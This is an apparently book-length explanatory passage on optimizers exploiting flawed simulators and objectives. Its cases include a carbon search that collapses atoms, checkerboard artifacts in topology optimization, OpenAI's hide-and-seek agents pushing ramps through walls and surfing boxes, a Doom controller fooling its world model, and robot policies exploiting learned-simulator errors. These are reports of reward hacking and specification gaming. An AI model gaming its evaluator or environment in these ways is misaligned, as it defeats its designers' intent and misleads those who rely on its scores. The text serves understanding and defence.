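The overflow was an arithmetic error in Feldt's simulator, so it counts as a numerical artifact. Punch's computer probably evaluated the physicists' model correctly, but the model left out whatever keeps real atoms apart at very short distances, so the problem there seems to be missing physics. Storing more digits wouldn't have helped. The test of halving the time step wouldn't have helped either, because the search compared the energies of fixed arrangements.

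Lehman and colleagues don't name the energy model, but the Buckingham potential, a common formula for atoms that aren't bonded to each other, shows how this can happen. It gives the energy of two atoms at a distance r as

V(r) = A · exp(−B · r) − C / r⁶

The first term represents the repulsion between the atoms' electron clouds, and the second represents a weak attraction. The attraction term is a good approximation when the atoms are far apart. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion rises only to A, while the attraction grows without limit.

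For carbon atoms in neighbouring molecules, realistic constants are A = 3,830 electronvolts, B = 3.6 per ångström and C = 25.3 electronvolts times ångström⁶. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. An electronvolt is a unit of energy, and an atom's typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.026 electronvolts.

| Distance (ångström) | Repulsion (electronvolts) | Attraction (electronvolts) | Total energy (electronvolts) |
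|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.0031 | 0.0072 | −0.0041 |
| 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | +2.5 |
| 0.79 | 223 | 104 | +119 |
| 0.5 | 633 | 1,619 | −986 |
| 0.1 | 2,672 | 25.3 million | −25.3 million |

The two atoms settle about 3.9 ångströms apart, where the energy has a shallow minimum. Pushing them closer takes more and more energy until they reach a barrier of 119 electronvolts at 0.79 ångströms. Inside the barrier, the energy drops below zero at about 0.63 ångströms and keeps falling. With real atoms, the energy would keep rising, because their positively charged nuclei repel each other more strongly the closer they get.

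An ordinary simulation starts with the atoms well apart and moves them in small steps according to the forces. The barrier is about 4,600 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature and about 460 times at 3,000 kelvin. In practice no pair of atoms will ever cross it, so the simulation can give good results however long it runs.

A global search doesn't need to cross the barrier, because it can propose positions on the other side. If it scatters 60 atoms at random in a cube 10 ångströms wide, at least one of the 1,770 pairs starts closer than 0.63 ångströms in roughly four out of five arrangements. In a first generation of 300 candidates, there is about a 90 per cent chance that some pair is closer than 0.1 ångströms. That pair alone has an energy below −25 million electronvolts, far lower than any real molecule could have.

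Selection then favours candidates that bring more atoms to the same place, because every close pair lowers the total energy further. If two atoms have the same position, the formula divides by zero, and standard floating-point arithmetic gives minus infinity. No candidate can score better than that in a search for the lowest energy, whereas an infinite force should have ruined a brake program's score.

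The physicists' model can't have been just this formula. Neighbouring atoms in a buckyball are about 1.4 ångströms apart, and at that distance the formula with these constants gives a strong repulsion of 21 electronvolts. A model that allows buckyballs also has to describe chemical bonds, and it may have failed at short distances for a different reason.

The people who vetted the model presumably compared it with known forms of carbon, in which atoms keep their normal distances. Agreement there is evidence that the model works at those distances, but the comparison doesn't test what happens when atoms nearly coincide. In the Buckingham example, replacing the curve below 1 ångström with a completely different one would not change the results of ordinary simulations.

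This formula is easy to repair. A modeller can fade out the attraction at short distances, add a steeper repulsion, or reject any arrangement in which two atoms are closer than 1 ångström. The physicists patched their own model to prevent atoms from occupying the same point, and the team reran the search. The new search also found very low energies, this time by violating another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

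Their decision to give up is understandable, because each patch removed one fault and nobody could tell how many were left. In 2026, an AI agent went through repeated repairs of this kind in the search for solar panel structures. Instead of patching the model, the physicists could have recorded the range of distances, densities and numbers of neighbours for which they had tested it, and rejected everything outside that range. This would have excluded atoms at a single point even if nobody had thought of that case. But it might also have excluded the new forms of carbon they were looking for, since a new structure can easily fall outside the range of the known ones. To judge those candidates, they would have needed a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics.

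## Checkerboard patterns in computer-designed structures

Evolutionary searches produced the overflow in the brake simulator and the collapsed carbon atoms. Engineers who design structures usually use gradient methods instead. Following the gradient led these methods to a simulator error too.

Topology optimization is an engineering technique that goes back to work by Bendsøe and Kikuchi in 1988. An engineer specifies a block of space, the loads, the supports and a limited amount of material, often half the block's volume. The program then computes where the material should go.

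### How the program distributes material

The program divides the block into small elements, usually squares in two-dimensional problems. Each element has a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Finite element analysis computes how the block deforms under the load. It calculates displacements only at points called nodes and interpolates between them. The simplest square element has a node at each corner. Force passes between neighbouring elements through the nodes they share.

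The score is the compliance, which is the force multiplied by the displacement of the point where it acts. If a load of 1,000 newtons moves a bracket by 2 millimetres, the compliance is 2 joules. A stiffer bracket that moves by 1 millimetre under the same load has a compliance of 1 joule, so a lower score is better.

A standard formula links the density ρ of an element to its stiffness E:

E(ρ) = ρᵖ · E₀

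Here E₀ is the stiffness of solid material and p is a penalty, often 3. When p is 3, an element at half density uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) explains that this makes intermediate densities inefficient and pushes the design toward elements that are either solid or empty. The formula is called SIMP, for Simple Isotropic Material with Penalization.

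The program also calculates how the compliance C would change if each element had slightly more material:

∂C/∂ρ = −2p · U / ρ

U is the elastic energy stored in the element. Material therefore moves toward elements that store a lot of energy for their density. A single analysis gives U for every element, so the search needs far fewer simulations than evolution does. *STORX*, an open-source teaching code (Mirzendehdel and Suresh, 2026), limits one 3,200-element example to 500 rounds, whereas a single run of Sims's virtual creatures could take 30,000 trials. But U comes from the finite element model, so if the model overstates the stiffness of some pattern, the gradient points toward that pattern.

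### Squares that touch only at their corners

Early results often contained regions where solid and empty elements alternated in a checkerboard pattern. According to Sigmund and Petersson, people once believed that these regions were some kind of optimal microstructure. Engineers had good reason to expect fine patterns, because replacing a large hole with several small ones generally makes a structure more efficient.

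A patch of four elements shows what is wrong. The lower-left and upper-right elements are solid, the other two are empty, and the patch repeats in every direction. Each element is 10 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres thick. Suppose someone stretches the pattern sideways until the stress in the solid squares is 10 newtons per square millimetre. (The calculation ignores the slight narrowing of stretched material.)

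Each solid square now carries 1,000 newtons, which a four-node element transmits through its corners, 500 newtons at each. At the centre of the patch, the lower-left square pulls the shared node left with 500 newtons and the upper-right square pulls it right with the same force. The forces balance, so the model treats the joint as sound.

The joint has no width, though. In the exact equations of elasticity, a force acting through a single point produces unlimited displacement, so a true checkerboard has no stiffness. This problem is not visible in the model's stress output, because every solid square has the same ordinary stress of 10 newtons per square millimetre.

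A vertical cut through the patch crosses one solid square and one empty one, so it carries 1,000 newtons. A solid patch stretched by the same amount would carry 2,000. In the model, the checkerboard therefore has exactly half the stiffness of a solid patch and uses half the material. The same balance of forces holds for stretching in any direction.

The table compares this with other ways to use half the material when the load pulls equally in both directions. It assumes a penalty of 3 and a Poisson's ratio of one third, close to aluminium's. The limit for real structures comes from the Hashin–Shtrikman bound, a classical result about composite materials.

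| Arrangement of half the material | Stiffness compared with solid |
|---|---|
| Every element at half density, under the SIMP formula | 12.5 per cent |
| Stiffest possible real arrangement of solid and empty regions | 25 per cent |
| Checkerboard, calculated with four-node elements | 50 per cent |
| Checkerboard, under the exact equations | 0 |

The checkerboard appears to be twice as stiff as anything an engineer could build from flat, solid parts with the same amount of material. It also appears four times as stiff as a uniform grey, so the penalty meant to produce clean designs increases the checkerboard's advantage. If the load pulls in only one direction, the checkerboard has no advantage over straight bars, which also provide half the stiffness for half the material.

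This is a numerical artifact that smaller elements can expose, just as a shorter time step can expose errors in simulated motion. An engineer can keep the finished design, divide each square into many smaller elements and analyse it again. The checkerboard's calculated stiffness then falls, because each solid square can deform near its corners. Rerunning the optimization on a finer mesh is a worse test, because the program can produce a finer checkerboard.

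### The error on paper

In a 1995 mathematical analysis, Díaz and Sigmund compared the stiffness that the finite element model gives a checkerboard with the stiffness of evenly distributed material, and concluded that the model overestimates the checkerboard's stiffness. A year later, Jog and Haber proposed a test that can identify unreliable combinations of elements and densities before anyone runs an optimization. Sigmund and Petersson describe both papers as useful guides to choosing stable elements.

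Both analyses covered elements with eight or nine nodes. The extra nodes let the sides of an element bend, which makes the weak corner joints easier to represent. These elements mostly prevent checkerboards in an older version of the method that models perforated materials directly. Under the SIMP formula, they prevent checkerboards only if the penalty is low enough. The limit was 2.29 in one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples.

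At a penalty of 2.29, grey material at half density has about 20 per cent of the stiffness of solid material. If the limit is the point where grey material and the checkerboard appear equally stiff, the better elements still gave the checkerboard about a fifth of solid stiffness when it should have had none. With the common penalty of 3, grey material falls to 12.5 per cent, and the checkerboard again appears stiffer.

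Better elements also take more computing time. A large mesh has about one node per element with four-node squares and about four with nine-node squares, so the program has to solve for about four times as many displacements. Sigmund and Petersson call this increase in time substantial.

### Filters

Some software dealt with checkerboards by smoothing the final picture. Sigmund and Petersson advise against this because it ignores the underlying problem, and they warn that many commercial programs smoothed their images automatically. The engineer would see an even grey region where the design contained disconnected squares. The student's supervisor in Tsukuba caught the flying robot by watching a video, but visual checks like this fail if the display hides the fault.

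Sigmund's 1994 filter works inside the optimization, replacing each element's gradient with a weighted average over the element and its eight neighbours. It removes checkerboards very effectively and takes little extra computing time. But it is a heuristic, because the program no longer follows the true gradient of the compliance, and as of 1998 nobody had proved what problem the filtered optimization was solving.

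A density filter averages the densities themselves before the program calculates any stiffness. Bourdin (2001) put this approach on a firmer mathematical footing and showed in numerical experiments that it copes with checkerboards. Mirzendehdel and Suresh use this formula for the filtered density of element e:

filtered density = Σ Hᵢ · ρᵢ / Σ Hᵢ

The sums run over all elements i within a radius r of element e. The weight Hᵢ equals r minus the distance between the centres of elements e and i, so closer elements count more.

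With a filter radius of 1.5 element widths, which the code uses in one of its examples, the element itself has a weight of 1.5, each neighbour across a side has 0.5, and each diagonal neighbour has about 0.09. In a checkerboard, a solid element has empty side neighbours, so its filtered density is only about 0.48, while an empty element has solid side neighbours and ends up at about 0.52. The whole region becomes an almost even grey, and with a penalty of 3 its stiffness is about an eighth that of solid material. A real arrangement of bars can be stiffer than that, so the optimizer no longer gains anything by producing a checkerboard.

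The filter also limits how thin a bar can be, which helps with a separate problem called mesh dependence. Sigmund and Petersson show the same beam optimized with 600 elements and with 5,400. The finer mesh produced a much more detailed structure, when ideally it would have shown the same structure more sharply. The physics is correct in this case, because finer structures are generally more efficient and the score ignores how hard they are to make. Very fine features also caused a problem in 2026, when a language-model search exploited sub-millimetre slivers in a ray tracer.

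Filtering loses detail. It blurs the edges between solid and empty regions and removes useful features smaller than the filter radius along with the harmful ones.

Still, filtering has lasted much better than the physicists' repair to the carbon model, after which the search simply exploited a different fault. Checkerboards alternate from one element to the next, and a filter suppresses any variation at that scale, whatever the load or the shape of the structure. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that suitable restrictions of this kind guarantee that the problem has a solution and prevent checkerboards from persisting as the mesh becomes finer.

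### Hinges and gaps inside elements

Two solid elements can also meet only at a corner without a checkerboard around them. The model then contains a hinge that passes force through one node and turns freely. Such a hinge can improve the computed performance of a flexible mechanism, such as a gripper made from one piece of plastic, because the parts are supposed to move. Averaging the gradients makes these hinges less likely but doesn't forbid them. *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges* (Poulsen, 2002) added a single constraint against both checkerboards and hinges. The constraint takes little computation, and its value should ideally be zero, so the engineer doesn't have to tune it.

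Researchers tried to save computing time by placing many density cells inside each element, which gives a detailed design from a coarse analysis. *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization* (Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar, 2018) cites speed-ups of about 3 times in two dimensions and 30 times in three. But this method allows a related exploit, in which the optimizer creates disconnected pieces within a single element. These are called QR-patterns because they look like QR codes.

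For example, suppose one four-node element is solid on the left and empty on the right, and a force pulls it sideways. The model can only stretch the two halves equally, so it gives the element half the stiffness of solid material. In reality, the empty half would do all the stretching. Programs usually give empty cells a tiny stiffness to keep the equations solvable. If that stiffness is a billionth of the solid value, the model overstates the stiffness of this element by a factor of about 250 million.

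According to Gupta and colleagues, a large enough filter suppresses QR-patterns but reduces the detail that the method was meant to provide, while another remedy, higher-order elements, quickly becomes computationally demanding. Their program checks for signs of the patterns and refines the analysis only where needed, and it was up to 10 times faster than the ordinary multi-resolution method on some problems. *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (2020), which deals with such patterns in another kind of simulation, describes ordinary checkerboards as "optimal mathematically but meaningless in reality".

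Checkerboards also appear in free material optimization, where the program chooses the stiffness of each element in every direction instead of a single density. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) warns that the pattern can be invisible in a plot of the result, because there is no single density to show. The researchers kept the coarse mesh for the design but calculated its response on a finer one. This addresses the cause directly but makes the calculation in every round larger.

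### Current software

Protection against checkerboards is now a standard software feature. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, a manual page for the commercial program Tosca Structure, describes the program's filter and says that a beam full of checkerboards is not a valid design. Mirzendehdel and Suresh present checkerboards to students as a well-known problem. They show an L-shaped bracket with and without filtering, and attribute the checkerboard to the overestimated stiffness of four-node elements.

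Their code can also sharpen the blurred edges with a second step, called projection, which moves densities above a threshold toward 1 and those below it toward 0. A parameter β controls the strength of this step. Projection can restore a checkerboard that the filter has blurred. With a threshold of 0.5 and β = 64, it turns the filtered checkerboard's densities of 0.52 and 0.48 into about 0.93 and 0.07. The solid and empty squares have swapped places, and the four-node model gives the restored checkerboard about 40 per cent of the stiffness of solid material.

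This result is calculated from the two formulas, and an optimizer that starts with weak projection and gradually strengthens it may never reach such a design. The possibility is still a good reason to reanalyse the finished structure on a finer mesh, even when the software has a filter.

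## Hide-and-seek agents that used flaws in the MuJoCo engine

In a 2019 hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI, one flaw in the MuJoCo engine became useful to agents only after hundreds of millions of trials, once their opponents had blocked the easier ways to win. Checkerboards, by contrast, appeared early in topology optimization because the finite element model overestimated their stiffness from the first round.

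Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine to see whether competition alone could lead to complex behaviour such as tool use. Their paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020.

### The game and the training

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The players were spheres controlled by a neural network. A player could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

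A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. At each step after that, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Neither team got points for touching a box or a ramp. Players also lost 10 points for going too far outside a square 18 metres wide.

The players learned by reinforcement learning against copies of themselves. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything.

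The researchers expected this to be the last strategy, but after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box first.

With the default setup, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the ramp defence, which took 34 hours at about 260,000 steps per second. When the researchers cut the batch of experience used for each network update to a quarter of the default size or less, the agents never reached that stage. A laboratory with a smaller budget might therefore never have seen box riding, and might have concluded that its simulator was sound.

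### Running away for ever

Early versions of the arena had no boundary. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, that hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward with it endlessly, which kept them out of the seekers' sight, and that they "would always win" this way. OpenAI's original caption, as Packt Hub reproduced it in 2019, describes hiders running endlessly with a box "in rare cases". The caption comes from the lab that ran the experiment, so the strategy was probably effective but uncommon.

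The physics was correct here. On a real endless plain, a hider with a head start and a large enough shield could do the same thing. The loophole was in the objective, because the researchers wanted the hiders to hide within a limited space, but neither the scoring nor the arena required it.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for leaving. The penalty is large enough to deter leaving if it applies at every step, since a hider can earn only 1 point per step. If it applied only once, leaving would still have been worthwhile, because a hider who stays out of sight for all 144 scored steps gets 144 points and one who is always visible loses 144.

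The behaviour still returned in a milder form in some simplified versions with one player per team and no walls. The hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, and the players never went on to use ramps.

Boundary penalties had a similar effect in a related game, where hiders had to protect food from seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers couldn't move, and trapped them there with boxes. The original penalty for hiders near the walls applied only after this phase. When the researchers applied it throughout the game, the hiders still trapped the seekers, by staying near the middle and using a long box to push them into the corner. This took about twice as much training to learn.

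### Pushing ramps through walls

Locking the ramps was a legitimate defence, but the hiders also found a way to remove them from the game. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, and the ramp went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI attributed this to the engine's contact physics.

MuJoCo's walls are never perfectly hard. For a single body pressing straight into a wall, the engine's contact rule reduces to a weighted average:

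a = (1 − d) · a_free + d · a_ref

Here a is the body's acceleration into the wall, and a_free is the acceleration it would have if the wall weren't there. The weight d sets how hard the wall is. A value of 1 would give a perfectly hard contact, which MuJoCo doesn't allow. The reference acceleration a_ref is the one that would remove the overlap smoothly. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, the documentation of an engine that follows MuJoCo's convention, gives it in the form

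a_ref = −b · u − k · p

where p is the depth of the overlap and u is the speed at which it grows. The constants b and k depend on a time constant, which is roughly how long the engine takes to remove an overlap. MuJoCo's default is 0.02 seconds, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, a page from the documentation of another engine. This makes k about 2,500 per second squared.

A steady push hardly gets into the wall. Suppose d is 0.95 and the push would accelerate a free ramp at 50 metres per second squared. The ramp stops when the two terms cancel, at a depth of

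p = (1 − d) · a_free / (d · k)

which is about 1 millimetre. A fast impact goes much deeper, because the wall needs time to slow the ramp down. At 5 metres per second, the ramp sinks almost 4 centimetres before it stops. At 7 metres per second, it sinks more than 5 centimetres, which is past the middle of a wall 10 centimetres thick. If an engine separates overlapping bodies by the shortest route, it will then push the ramp out on the far side.

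These speeds and thicknesses are illustrative, and the hiders may have used a different route. The corner probably mattered because two walls push the ramp in different directions there, and a push out of one wall can drive it further into the other. The hider's grip adds another force that the engine has to balance against the forces from both walls.

Ramp removal is a numerical artifact, since a solid ramp can't physically pass through an intact wall. But rerunning the game with half the time step might not reveal it. MuJoCo defines its soft contacts in continuous time, so the 4 centimetres of overlap in the example would stay almost the same however short the step. An engineer would also have to shorten the time constant, which makes the wall stiffer and brings back the risk of a false rebound. In September 2026 MuJoCo gained an experimental integrator that replaces a contact too stiff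 for the time step with the stiffest one that won't rebound, although it also damps the contact more.

In their simpler version of the game, which had a single room in a fixed place, the researchers penalized players for bringing an object outside the arena. This removed the benefit of pushing a ramp through the wall and required no change to the engine. Players couldn't lock ramps in that version, so the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then blocked the doors with boxes, which was the kind of solution the researchers wanted.

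Packt Hub's list also includes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. Contact response may have added speed, as it did when it threw Sims's jumpers into the air. But a ramp can also turn forward motion into height under correct physics. A runner at 5 metres per second could rise about 1.3 metres this way, so we can't tell from the description alone whether the seekers exploited an error.

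### Riding on boxes

To get over a shelter when the hiders had locked the ramps, a seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. It then grabbed the box beneath it and moved toward the shelter, and the box moved with it. The researchers called this surfing.

Baker and colleagues explain that a player's movement command applied a force to its body whether or not the player was touching the ground. A real person standing on a box and holding on to it could at best jerk it along in small hops, because the forces between person and box cancel. The forces should also have canceled when Sims's jumpers struck their own parts together.

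In the game, the force came from outside both the player and the box. Suppose the two have a combined mass of 50 kilograms, the movement command applies 300 newtons, and friction with the floor opposes it with 200. The remaining 100 newtons accelerate both at 2 metres per second squared, so they move 4 metres from rest in two seconds.

MuJoCo computed the motion correctly for the forces it received, although Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator. A player with a small jet engine could ride a box this way. The error was in how the researchers modelled walking, so box riding is a case of missing physics. A shorter time step or harder contacts would make no difference. An obvious patch would be to apply the force only while a player touches the floor, or to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the player is standing on.

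The researchers left box riding in the game and counted it as one of the six strategies. The hiders partly countered it by locking the boxes during the preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. But the hiders' score kept falling even after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

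Competition also makes exploits harder to detect. When one team gains a point in this game, the other loses one, so no single score becomes suspiciously high. Baker and colleagues note that the score doesn't reliably show whether the players are improving. They tracked how far objects moved instead, but box riding increased box movement only slightly. Pushing a ramp through a wall has no value until the seekers know how to use ramps, so someone who inspected the first 50 million games could easily have missed it.

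### Moving a policy to another engine

The hide-and-seek agents never had to work in the real world. In many other reinforcement learning projects, researchers train a policy (the controller that chooses each action) in one engine and hope it will work elsewhere. A natural check is to run the policy in a second engine that simulates the same task.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) did this for five standard tasks. They used MuJoCo, Bullet and Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), plus a simple hand-written simulation of a cart balancing a pole. For each combination of task, engine and learning algorithm, they trained 100 policies that differed only in their random starting numbers. They tested each policy 100 times in every available version of the task. The table gives some of the average scores. The maximum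 score is 200 for the cart and the single pendulum. PPO and TD3 are common learning algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | Training engine | Score in training engine | Score in another engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, PPO | Bullet | 195 | 13 in ODE |
| Cart and pole, PPO | ODE | 195 | 23 in Bullet |
| Single pendulum, TD3 | Bullet | 182 | 2 in MuJoCo |
| Single pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | 199 | 112 in Bullet |
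| Double pendulum, PPO | Bullet | 1,855 | 95 in MuJoCo |
| Double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | 1,141 in Bullet |
| Four-legged walker, TD3 | Bullet | 2,012 | −1,407 in MuJoCo |
| Four-legged walker, TD3 | MuJoCo | 600 | 345 in Bullet |

Policies trained in MuJoCo usually kept a good part of their score in Bullet, while policies trained in Bullet failed almost completely in MuJoCo. Results also varied a lot between policies trained the same way. About half of the cart policies trained in ODE with the DQN algorithm reached the maximum score in the hand-written simulation, and others did much worse.

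These drops are large, but there is little reason to think the policies were exploiting numerical errors. A cart with a pole on it moves slowly and doesn't collide with anything, so any decent engine should compute its motion accurately. A fall from 195 to 13 more likely comes from a difference in the setup, such as how hard each command pushes the cart. The two versions of the four-legged walker differed in what the policy could observe, which is why Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro expected poor transfer from Bullet.

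Newer results are just as mixed. *PolySim* (2025) tested policies that make a simulated humanoid imitate recorded movements. Those trained in Isaac Gym succeeded every time there but 32 per cent of the time in Isaac Sim, even though both simulators come from Nvidia. Policies trained in a third simulator, Genesis, succeeded 72 per cent of the time in Isaac Sim and 4 per cent in Isaac Gym. *PolySim* proposes training in several simulators at once, so that a policy can't rely on the peculiarities of one.

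In *UniLab* (2026), by contrast, policies lost hardly any performance when moved between two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, without retraining. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent for walking, dancing and a flip off a wall, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run. The researchers kept each policy's original scoring rules when they switched engines, so the comparison is cleaner than one between separately written versions of a task.

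A single setting can determine whether a policy still works in a different simulator. *SKooP* (2026) describes moving a legged robot's policies from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed, to zero by default. The robot failed in MuJoCo when rotor inertia was zero. At 0.005 kilogram square metres, none of the reported tests failed, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym. The policies' dependence on this setting doesn't mean they had been using a flaw to gain a higher score.

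A lower score in a second engine is therefore a reason to investigate. An engineer can first match the two engines' settings, then check the robot's movement and energy in the original engine. If a walking robot scores well only while its feet sink into the floor and bounce out, it is probably using an exploit. If it walks normally in the first engine but stumbles in the second because its motors respond differently, it isn't using an exploit.

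A policy can also work in a second engine and still be an exploit. If the researchers had copied the game into Bullet with the same movement command, the seekers could have ridden boxes there too, and hiders in an unbounded arena could have kept running. A second engine might well have stopped the hiders' ramp at the wall, though, because that trick depended on MuJoCo's contact response.

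## A game-playing agent that fooled its learned simulator

The hide-and-seek ramp went through the wall because of a documented contact rule that programmers had written into MuJoCo. A learned simulator, often called a world model, has no such rule. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, and researchers use it where a physics program would be too slow or too hard to write. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a controller entirely inside a learned simulator and then ran it in the real game, so we know its score in both.

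### Training inside a prediction

The game was Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, which is a version of the shooter Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A game stops after 2,100 steps, about a minute, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

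Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained one network to compress each frame from 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours) to 64. A second network learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. Its inputs were the current frame, the player's move and a memory of 1,024 numbers that it updated at every step.

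The second network gives probabilities for several possible outcomes instead of predicting a single next frame, and the program picks one outcome at random. This suits a game in which a monster either shoots a fireball or doesn't, because an average of the two would match neither.

The controller had only 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 frame numbers and 1,024 memory numbers. It multiplied each number by its weight, added up the results, and moved left, right or not at all depending on the total. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the weights. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller played 16 games. All training used the second network's predictions in place of Doom.

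### Monsters that never fired

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move the player that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some of the predicted games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved the player in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The first is that the network only approximates the game, and the controller can reach situations far from the training data, where the predictions are wrong. The recordings probably made such situations easy to reach. A random player survives 210 steps on average, so a controller that lasts 2,000 steps spends most of the game past the end of a typical recording.

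The second reason is that the controller could read the network's memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine instead of just the screen. A human player can react to a fireball only once it is visible, but the controller could react to whatever pattern in the memory's 1,024 numbers came before a fireball, and choose the move that led the network to predict something else.

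The paper doesn't separate the two causes. Taking the memory away would have made the trick harder, but it would also have made the controller somewhat less skilled. In a car racing game, where the controller trained in the real game, access to the memory raised its average score from 632 to 906.

### Simulated and real scores

Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick less reliable by adding randomness to the predictions through a setting called temperature. In its usual form, the program raises the probability of each outcome to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two outcomes, one with probability p, this gives

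p_new = p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ))

Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives a monster a 5 per cent chance of starting to shoot at some step. At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 5 per cent. At 1.3 it rises to about 9 per cent, at 0.5 it falls to 0.3 per cent, and at 0.1 it is less than one in a trillion. A higher temperature also makes each outcome vary more, so a fireball's path becomes less predictable.

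The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature during training | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
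| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived almost every predicted game to the end but did no better than random moves in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the monsters in this simulator never shot, whatever the player did. Unlike in the case of the vanishing fireballs, the controller didn't have to find a trick. Nearly any controller would have got a perfect score, so evolution didn't select for the ability to dodge.

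Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back, so dodging became useful. It probably also disrupted the trick, because the controller has to push the network's memory in a particular direction to stop a fireball from forming, and random changes at every step make that harder. Dodging still works when a fireball's path is a little unpredictable. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game.

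With too much randomness, the player sometimes dies however well the controller plays, so the score reflects skill less and the controller has less to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, the average score in the real game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the task. But the controller was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

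They couldn't have chosen the temperature from the simulated scores, because the two highest went with the two lowest real scores. They had to test in the real game. The exact value of 1.15 is also uncertain. The score of 1,092 is one controller's average over 100 games, with an uncertainty of about 56 steps. Its lead over 868 is therefore probably more than luck in those games, but another training run could easily have favoured a different temperature.

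Adjusting the temperature also can't correct every error, because it mostly changes how often the network's existing predictions occur. The network couldn't keep track of the number of monsters in the room, and no temperature setting would have fixed that.

### Errors with no line of code to fix

When Cheney's soft robots shrank to get a longer time step, the researchers could find the rule responsible and change it. The Doom predictor has about 1.7 million learned numbers, many of which contribute to every prediction, and no line of code makes a certain movement remove fireballs.

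The usual checks don't work well either. An engineer can't halve the time step, because the network learned to predict one fixed interval. Calculating the total energy is also difficult when the state is a list of 64 numbers with no stated mass or speed. The remaining option is to collect data where the predictions are wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed doing this in a loop for harder tasks: run the controller in the real environment, record what happens, retrain the network, and train the controller again.

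In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind on a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They recorded 16.5 hours of the robot moving around and handling things, then trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters to predict its camera images. Policies trained in this simulator learned to exploit its errors. In one case, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it as if pulled by an invisible force.

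The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, where the box did neither, and retrained the network with the new recordings added. They did this seven times and added 4.4 hours of data. This is an efficient way to choose what to record, since the optimizer has already found where the simulator predicts better results than the real robot gets. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 out of 10 attempts.

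That is a good result for a policy that never practised on the robot, but it doesn't show how much the seven rounds helped, because the published comparison includes only finished methods. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded 7 times out of 10, and ten attempts are too few to establish a real difference between 7 successes and 8.

A smaller network did much worse as the simulator. Policies trained in it failed all ten real attempts on the box task and on two other tasks. On the box task, Amigo and colleagues also had each network predict the same recorded sequence several times. The small network's predictions were wrong but varied little, much like those of the Doom simulator at low temperature. They differed from one another by only about 28 per cent as much as they differed from the truth, compared with 67 per cent for the large network.

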